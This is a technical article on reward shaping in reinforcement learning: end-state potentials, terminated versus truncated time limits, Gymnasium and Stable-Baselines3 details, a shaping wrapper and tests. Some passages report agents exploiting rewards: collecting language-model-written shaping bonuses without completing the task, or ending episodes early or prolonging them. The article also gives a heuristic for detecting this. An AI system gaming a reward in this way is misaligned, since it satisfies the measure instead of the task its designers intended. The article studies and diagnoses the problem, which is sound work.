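An ideal potential doesn't guarantee success either. In the trading game from *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, the potential was the exact optimal value for a version of the game without limits on trading speed. With this potential, the expected shaped reward on each step is a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the agent's trading speed and the best one, so an agent could in principle learn by considering only the immediate reward. In five pairs of runs, shaping reduced the typical error in trading speed by 1.76 on average, but the 95% interval was −4.50 to 8.02, and only three of the five pairs improved. Shaping also made the rewards about 75% more variable from step to step, which may have offset some of the benefit.

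### When a time-out looks like the goal

Müller and Kudenko came closer to observing an altered policy when they trained Q-learning agents in the grid task described earlier. Their shift cancels the step penalty in that task but adds 20 to the last reward. They set the potential to zero both at the goal and at a time limit of 250 steps. Apart from the potential's guidance towards the goal, an ordinary step earns 0 and the last step earns 19.

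The agent gets this 19 both when it reaches the goal and when time runs out, so the first time-out makes an ordinary cell look as good as the goal. In some runs, the agent kept going back to a cell where an earlier episode had stopped, and it did not learn the task within 250,000 steps. In other runs with the same settings, it learned very quickly.

The goal was still the better destination. An agent that loops around such a cell receives the 19 only once every 250 steps. If it does not observe the time and treats the time limit as termination, its value estimate for the loop settles at about 1.4. A known route to the goal is worth more than that from anywhere within about 50 moves, but the stuck agents' estimates did not reflect such a route. Müller and Kudenko expect these agents to recover eventually, once random moves have taken them to the goal often enough, and think that longer episodes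 would help.

The problem did not appear in the experiments with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In both Cart Pole and Mountain Car, the ten runs with a well-chosen shift gave similar results. Mountain Car is the more informative test because it also has a reward of −1 per step and a short time limit of 200 steps.

### Policies that did change

It is hard to find a clear case in which a non-zero end potential made a trained agent learn the wrong policy. Grześ's two-goal example is a calculation, not an experiment with a trained agent. Devlin and Kudenko's agents settled on the worst outcome only when the bonuses were not potential-based. The eight-room comparison in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* kept the end potential, but it evaluated a learner that never received the shaping rewards. Canonaco and colleagues trained a single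 learner with uncorrected shaping on the same task, and it did well. There may be more cases in areas such as imitation learning and language-model training.

Mishandled time limits have changed learned behaviour more visibly, though in agents without shaping. Pardo and colleagues found agents that always went to the nearer of two goals, and one-legged robots that threw themselves forward just before the limit. These results are relevant to shaping because a missing value and a leftover potential affect the same part of the return, with the same discounting. Agents that respond to one error would probably respond to the other if it were as large.

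A similar error occurs in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks, many such programs wrongly give end states a value of zero. The agent then gains by ending the episode early or by prolonging it, depending on the sign of the inferred rewards. A program that always favours early endings can score well by accident in a task where finishing quickly is right.

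In robotics, researchers have mostly measured scores, which do not show whether the preferred behaviour changed. Reda et al. and Rudin et al. both obtained higher rewards by bootstrapping at time limits. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) examined why SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, had lagged behind PPO in training thousands of simulated legged robots at once. One cause they name is that treating time-outs as failures drops future rewards from the critic's targets.

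Relabelling time-outs does not fully correct the problem, because after a time-out the simulator reports the first state of the next episode. A learner that bootstraps from this state uses the wrong value. Sabatini and colleagues stored the state from just before the reset and recalculated its value at every update, since a saved value would soon be out of date. SAC then matched PPO on seven robots, but they had also limited the range of actions, made early exploration gentler and used rewards from several steps in each update. They did not test the time-out correction on its own, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

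*AGILE* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour, because it reports how episodes ended. A simulated humanoid robot learned to stand up, with bad endings handled either by a hand-tuned penalty or by a method based on value estimates. Over five seeds, more episodes lasted until the time limit with the value-based method, so fewer ended badly, and results varied much less between seeds. The comparison shows that the value a designer gives to an ending affects how often a robot fails, but it does not involve a potential.

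Shaping rewards that are not potential-based can do more damage. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for PPO agents. On a small grid with lava, agents averaged a 64.4% success rate over ten seeds without shaping and 38.2% with the model's first attempt, although results varied widely between seeds. A common fault was that the agent could collect shaping rewards without completing the task. Wang and colleagues note that a bonus on every step can favour longer episodes, as adding a positive constant to every reward does.

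They look for this fault by flagging agents whose average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while their success rate is below 20%. They call the rule a heuristic, not proof that an agent is exploiting the reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results support this caution. Their three failed agents on the wall grid collected more than 2.5 per episode and almost never reached the goal, so the rule would have flagged all three, even though going to the goal was still the best policy.

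## How can an implementation be written and tested?

An agent can fail with correct shaping and succeed with a leftover end-state term, so it is better to check the shaping code directly than to judge it by training results. The potential should be zero at a true ending or a deadline, and should keep its usual value at a truncation if the learner bootstraps there. Mistakes usually come from confusing these kinds of ending or using the wrong last state.

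### Two flags instead of one

In Gymnasium, training code advances the environment by calling a function named `step`. Before version 0.26 of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, this function returned a single flag, `done`, for every kind of ending. It now returns two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. If either is true, the environment needs a reset. Only `terminated` should remove the next state's value from the learner's target:

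r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′).

Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* lists this as a change from (1 − done) to (1 − terminated).

The old interface reported time limits in a separate dictionary of extra information, `info`, which many programmers overlooked. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled both termination and truncation correctly. The developers considered packing this information into `done`, but rejected the idea because old code would have kept running without errors and kept ignoring truncation.

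A programmer can still merge the flags with a line such as `done = terminated or truncated`, which a GitHub user reported in a DQN agent. The line is harmless if `done` only controls when the environment resets, but wrong if it also controls whether the agent bootstraps.

Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper always issues `truncated` when the limit is reached, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*. A designer who uses it for a real deadline therefore has to change the flag to `terminated`, and can add the time to the observations with another wrapper, `TimeAwareObservation`.

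### A shaping wrapper

A *wrapper* is code between an environment and the learner that alters what passes between them. The wrapper in the pseudocode below adds the shaping reward. The designer sets `deadline` to true if the time limit is part of the task, and `bootstraps` to true if the learner bootstraps at truncations.

```
on reset:
    obs, info = env.reset()
    phi = potential(env.state)
    return obs, info

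on step(action):
    obs, r, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    if deadline and truncated:
        terminated, truncated = True, False
    stop = terminated or (truncated and not bootstraps)
    next_phi = 0 if stop else potential(env.state)
    F = gamma * next_phi - phi
    phi = next_phi
    info["task_reward"] = r
    return obs, r + F, terminated, truncated, info
```

At a deadline, the wrapper changes both the potential and the flag. If it changed only the potential, a learner that bootstraps on `truncated` would add a value for rewards the agent can never receive. If the agent reaches the goal on the last permitted step, both flags may be true, and the wrapper correctly treats this as a termination.

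The shaping wrapper computes the potential from the full state because the observation may not contain enough information, as on the lava grid. The time-limit wrapper must go between the environment and the shaping wrapper. Otherwise the shaping wrapper never receives the `truncated` flag and can't set the potential to zero at a deadline.

The wrapper's γ must also equal the learner's. If the wrapper uses γ_w and the learner uses γ, the potential of each intermediate state s_t leaves behind

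γ^(t−1) (γ_w − γ)Φ(s_t).

With γ_w = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that waits forever in a state with potential 1 collects a discounted total of 1 from these leftover terms.

The right setting for `bootstraps` depends on the library. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of learning algorithms, bootstraps at time limits in its PPO. Josh00-Lu proposed adding this to another library, CleanRL, in *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*. In the discussion, one user reported that CleanRL had performed much worse than Stable-Baselines3 on one of their environments until they added bootstrapping from the last observation. This is an anecdote, but it shows why a designer should check how the learner's code handles time limits, since two versions of PPO may differ.

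### Parallel environments that reset themselves

Most training code runs many copies of an environment at once. When an episode ends in one copy, that copy usually resets automatically while the others continue. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three modes in Gymnasium:

- In next-step mode, the default, `step` returns the true last observation. The following call ignores the agent's action and returns the first observation of the new episode.
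- In same-step mode, `step` returns the new episode's first observation at once and puts the true last observation in `info["final_obs"]`.
- In disabled mode, the training code has to reset finished copies itself.

Each mode can lead to a different mistake. In next-step mode, the learner may treat the reset as an ordinary move from the old episode's last state to the new episode's first state, and it should leave this false step out of its training data. In same-step mode, the learner may bootstrap from the new episode's first state. *The Value of Autoresetting* (pseudo-rnd-thoughts) explains that the learner should instead pass the observation in `final_obs` through its value network.

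Shaping code can make the same mistake. Suppose a time limit on the simplified lava grid stops an agent next to the goal, where the potential is −1/12. If the shaping code takes the potential from the state after the reset, it uses the start state's potential of −1, which makes the last shaping reward too low by about 0.91.

If the learner bootstraps from the same wrong state, the potential cancels and hides the mistake:

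γΦ(s₀′) + γ[V(s₀′) − Φ(s₀′)] = γV(s₀′),

where s₀′ is the new episode's first state. The learner then values the end of one episode as though it were the start of the next, just as it would without shaping.

The simplest way to protect the shaping code from automatic resets is to wrap each environment before combining the copies, so that the wrapper finishes its calculation before the reset. Stable-Baselines3's *Vectorized Environments* describes an option for doing this. The learner still has to select the right observation for bootstrapping.

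Code written for one mode doesn't work correctly in another, so an update can introduce the error. Gymnasium's parallel environments used same-step mode before version 1.0, and Towers notes that they stored the last observation under a different name, `final_observation`. Programmers can check the current mode in `metadata["autoreset_mode"]`.

Stable-Baselines3's interface for parallel environments still returns a single flag, `dones`, for both termination and truncation. When an episode ends, it returns the first observation of the next episode. The true last observation is in `info["terminal_observation"]`, and `info["TimeLimit.truncated"]` is true if the episode ended by truncation alone. The library's own algorithms use both entries, but custom code that uses only `dones` wrongly treats truncation as termination.

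### Replay buffers and multi-step returns

Algorithms that use experience replay store past steps in a *replay buffer*. If the buffer uses the same flag for terminations and time limits, the learner can't determine later whether to bootstrap. If it then treats time limits as terminations, the shaped return again includes the end-state term.

Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm* shows that the library replaces the reset observation with the true last observation before storing a finished episode's last step. It also passes time-limit information to the buffer, which can keep it in a separate `timeouts` array. However, if a saved buffer from before version 2.1.0 lacks the time-limit setting, the library loads it with time-limit handling switched off, so the learner treats every stored ending as a termination.

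The memory-saving option `optimize_memory_usage` creates another exception. With it, the buffer reads each next observation from the following entry instead of storing a separate copy. After an episode ends, that entry belongs to a new episode. A bug report on GitHub includes a short Mountain Car script that fails with this option and works without it. The script also turns off the special handling of time limits, which is incompatible with the option. A designer who needs the option should therefore treat the learner as one that does not bootstrap at truncations, and set the potential to zero there.

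Some algorithms learn from several consecutive rewards at once. Suppose one normally uses three, but a time limit stops the episode after two. It should use those two rewards and the value of the last state, discounted by γ². The two shaping rewards add up to γ²Φ(s_T) − Φ(s), so the potential of the last state cancels as usual.

If the learner instead takes its third reward from the next episode and bootstraps from the state after it, the target contains an error of

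γ²[Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀′)],

in addition to the wrong task rewards. For an episode that stops next to the goal on the simplified lava grid, this is about 0.90, almost as much as the reward for reaching the goal.

### A full buffer is not an ending

PPO collects a *rollout*, a fixed number of steps from each environment, and then updates its policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used rollouts of 128 steps in each of eight environments, so a 324-step episode continued across two or three updates.

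When a rollout ends partway through an episode, neither flag is true, so the learner should bootstrap from the next state and the potential should keep its usual value. A wrapper that computes each shaping reward as the agent moves uses the right potential automatically. A mistake is more likely if a programmer adds the shaping rewards to a finished batch, because the state after the last step may be missing. Using zero for its potential would add a false shaping reward of about 0.74 whenever a rollout on the lava grid stopped nine moves from the goal.

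When a time limit ends an episode, Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* adds γ times the value of `terminal_observation` to the last reward. When the rollout is full, it calculates the value of the latest observation and uses it for any episode that is still running.

Programmers also have to avoid counting the next state's value twice. *rl-triton* gives the rule for TD(λ), a method that averages over returns of different lengths. If the rollout stops in the middle of an episode, the next state's value enters the last target in two parts, with weights of γ(1 − λ) and γλ. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, these are 0.0495 and 0.9405, which add up to 0.99. If a time limit ends the episode on the last step of the rollout, the value enters once, with a weight of γ, and nothing carries over from outside the rollout.

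### Three tests

The first two tests need only a scripted path and no learning. The earlier example works well, with three moves through potentials of 2, 4, 6 and 10, and γ = 0.9. The tester adds up the shaping rewards, discounted by the learner's discount factor.

1. If the path ends in a termination, the total must equal −Φ(s₀), or −2.00.
2. If it ends in a truncation and the learner bootstraps, the total before bootstrapping must equal γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), or 5.29.

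Running both tests helps to identify the error, as the table shows.

| Code | Terminated | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2.00 | 5.29 |
| Keeps the potential at every ending | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Sets the potential to zero at every ending | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Uses the next episode's first state at a truncation | −2.00 | −0.54 |
| Omits the last shaping reward | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Uses γ = 1 in the wrapper | −1.06 | 7.04 |

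The potentials have to differ from one another and from zero. On the lava grid, a path into the lava would reveal that the code ignores terminations, but a path to the goal would not, because the distance formula already gives the goal a potential of zero. Running two episodes in a row is also worthwhile, because the wrapper may fail to update its stored potential on reset. A third run should treat the time limit as a deadline, and the result must again be −2.00.

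These sums do not show whether the learner bootstraps. To check this, the tester can set the task reward to zero and replace the value network with a function that always returns 5. At the truncation, the last shaping reward is 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, so the last target should be 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. Stable-Baselines3's PPO should also store 7.5 in the rollout buffer as the reward for that step. A result of 3 means the learner does not bootstrap. At a termination, the target should be −6.

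The third test uses a task small enough to solve exactly, for example with *value iteration*, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The optimal actions in every non-terminal state must be the same with and without shaping.

The earlier task with two corridors, whose last cells have potentials of 1000 and 10, is a suitable test. Suppose the designer's formula gives each goal the same potential as the cell before it. With correct code, the two routes are still worth 0 and 99. If the code keeps the goals' potentials instead of setting them to zero, the routes are worth about 980 and 109, so the worthless goal looks better. The worthless goal also looks better if the code omits the last shaping reward.

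Such extreme potentials are useful because faulty code might still leave the best route unchanged under a sensible potential. The tester can also repeat the test with many random potentials. The test should compare all the actions that tie for best, since rounding may change which one the solver selects. A stricter version checks that every shaped action value equals the original value minus Φ(s).

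The solver should use the same shaping-reward code as the agent, and its states should include the remaining time if there is a deadline. If the training limit is only a truncation, the exact solution does not depend on it, so this test cannot replace the second test or the check on bootstrapping.

### Reporting the original return

The results should give the return from the task reward separately from the shaped return, because the shaped return depends on the designer's choice of potential even when the code is correct. The undiscounted total can be even more misleading, as in the failed runs on the wall grid.

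Khabibullaev and Dandekar used shaping only in training and evaluated their agents on the task reward alone. Every 20,000 steps, they tested each agent on 20 maps it had not trained on, and at the end on 100. In the final test, they ran the agents both by sampling actions from the policy and by taking the most likely action at every step.

Training logs should also separate the task reward from the shaping reward. Stable-Baselines3 reports `ep_rew_mean`, by default the average total reward over the last 100 episodes, from rewards recorded by a wrapper called Monitor. If Monitor is outside the shaping wrapper, this average includes the shaping rewards. The `get_original_reward` function in the library's reward normaliser returns the reward before rescaling, which still includes any shaping added earlier. The `task_reward` entry in the pseudocode holds the reward without shaping.

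It also helps to report how many episodes ended in success, failure and truncation. On the lava grid, for example, the original return alone does not show whether an agent dies or wanders.
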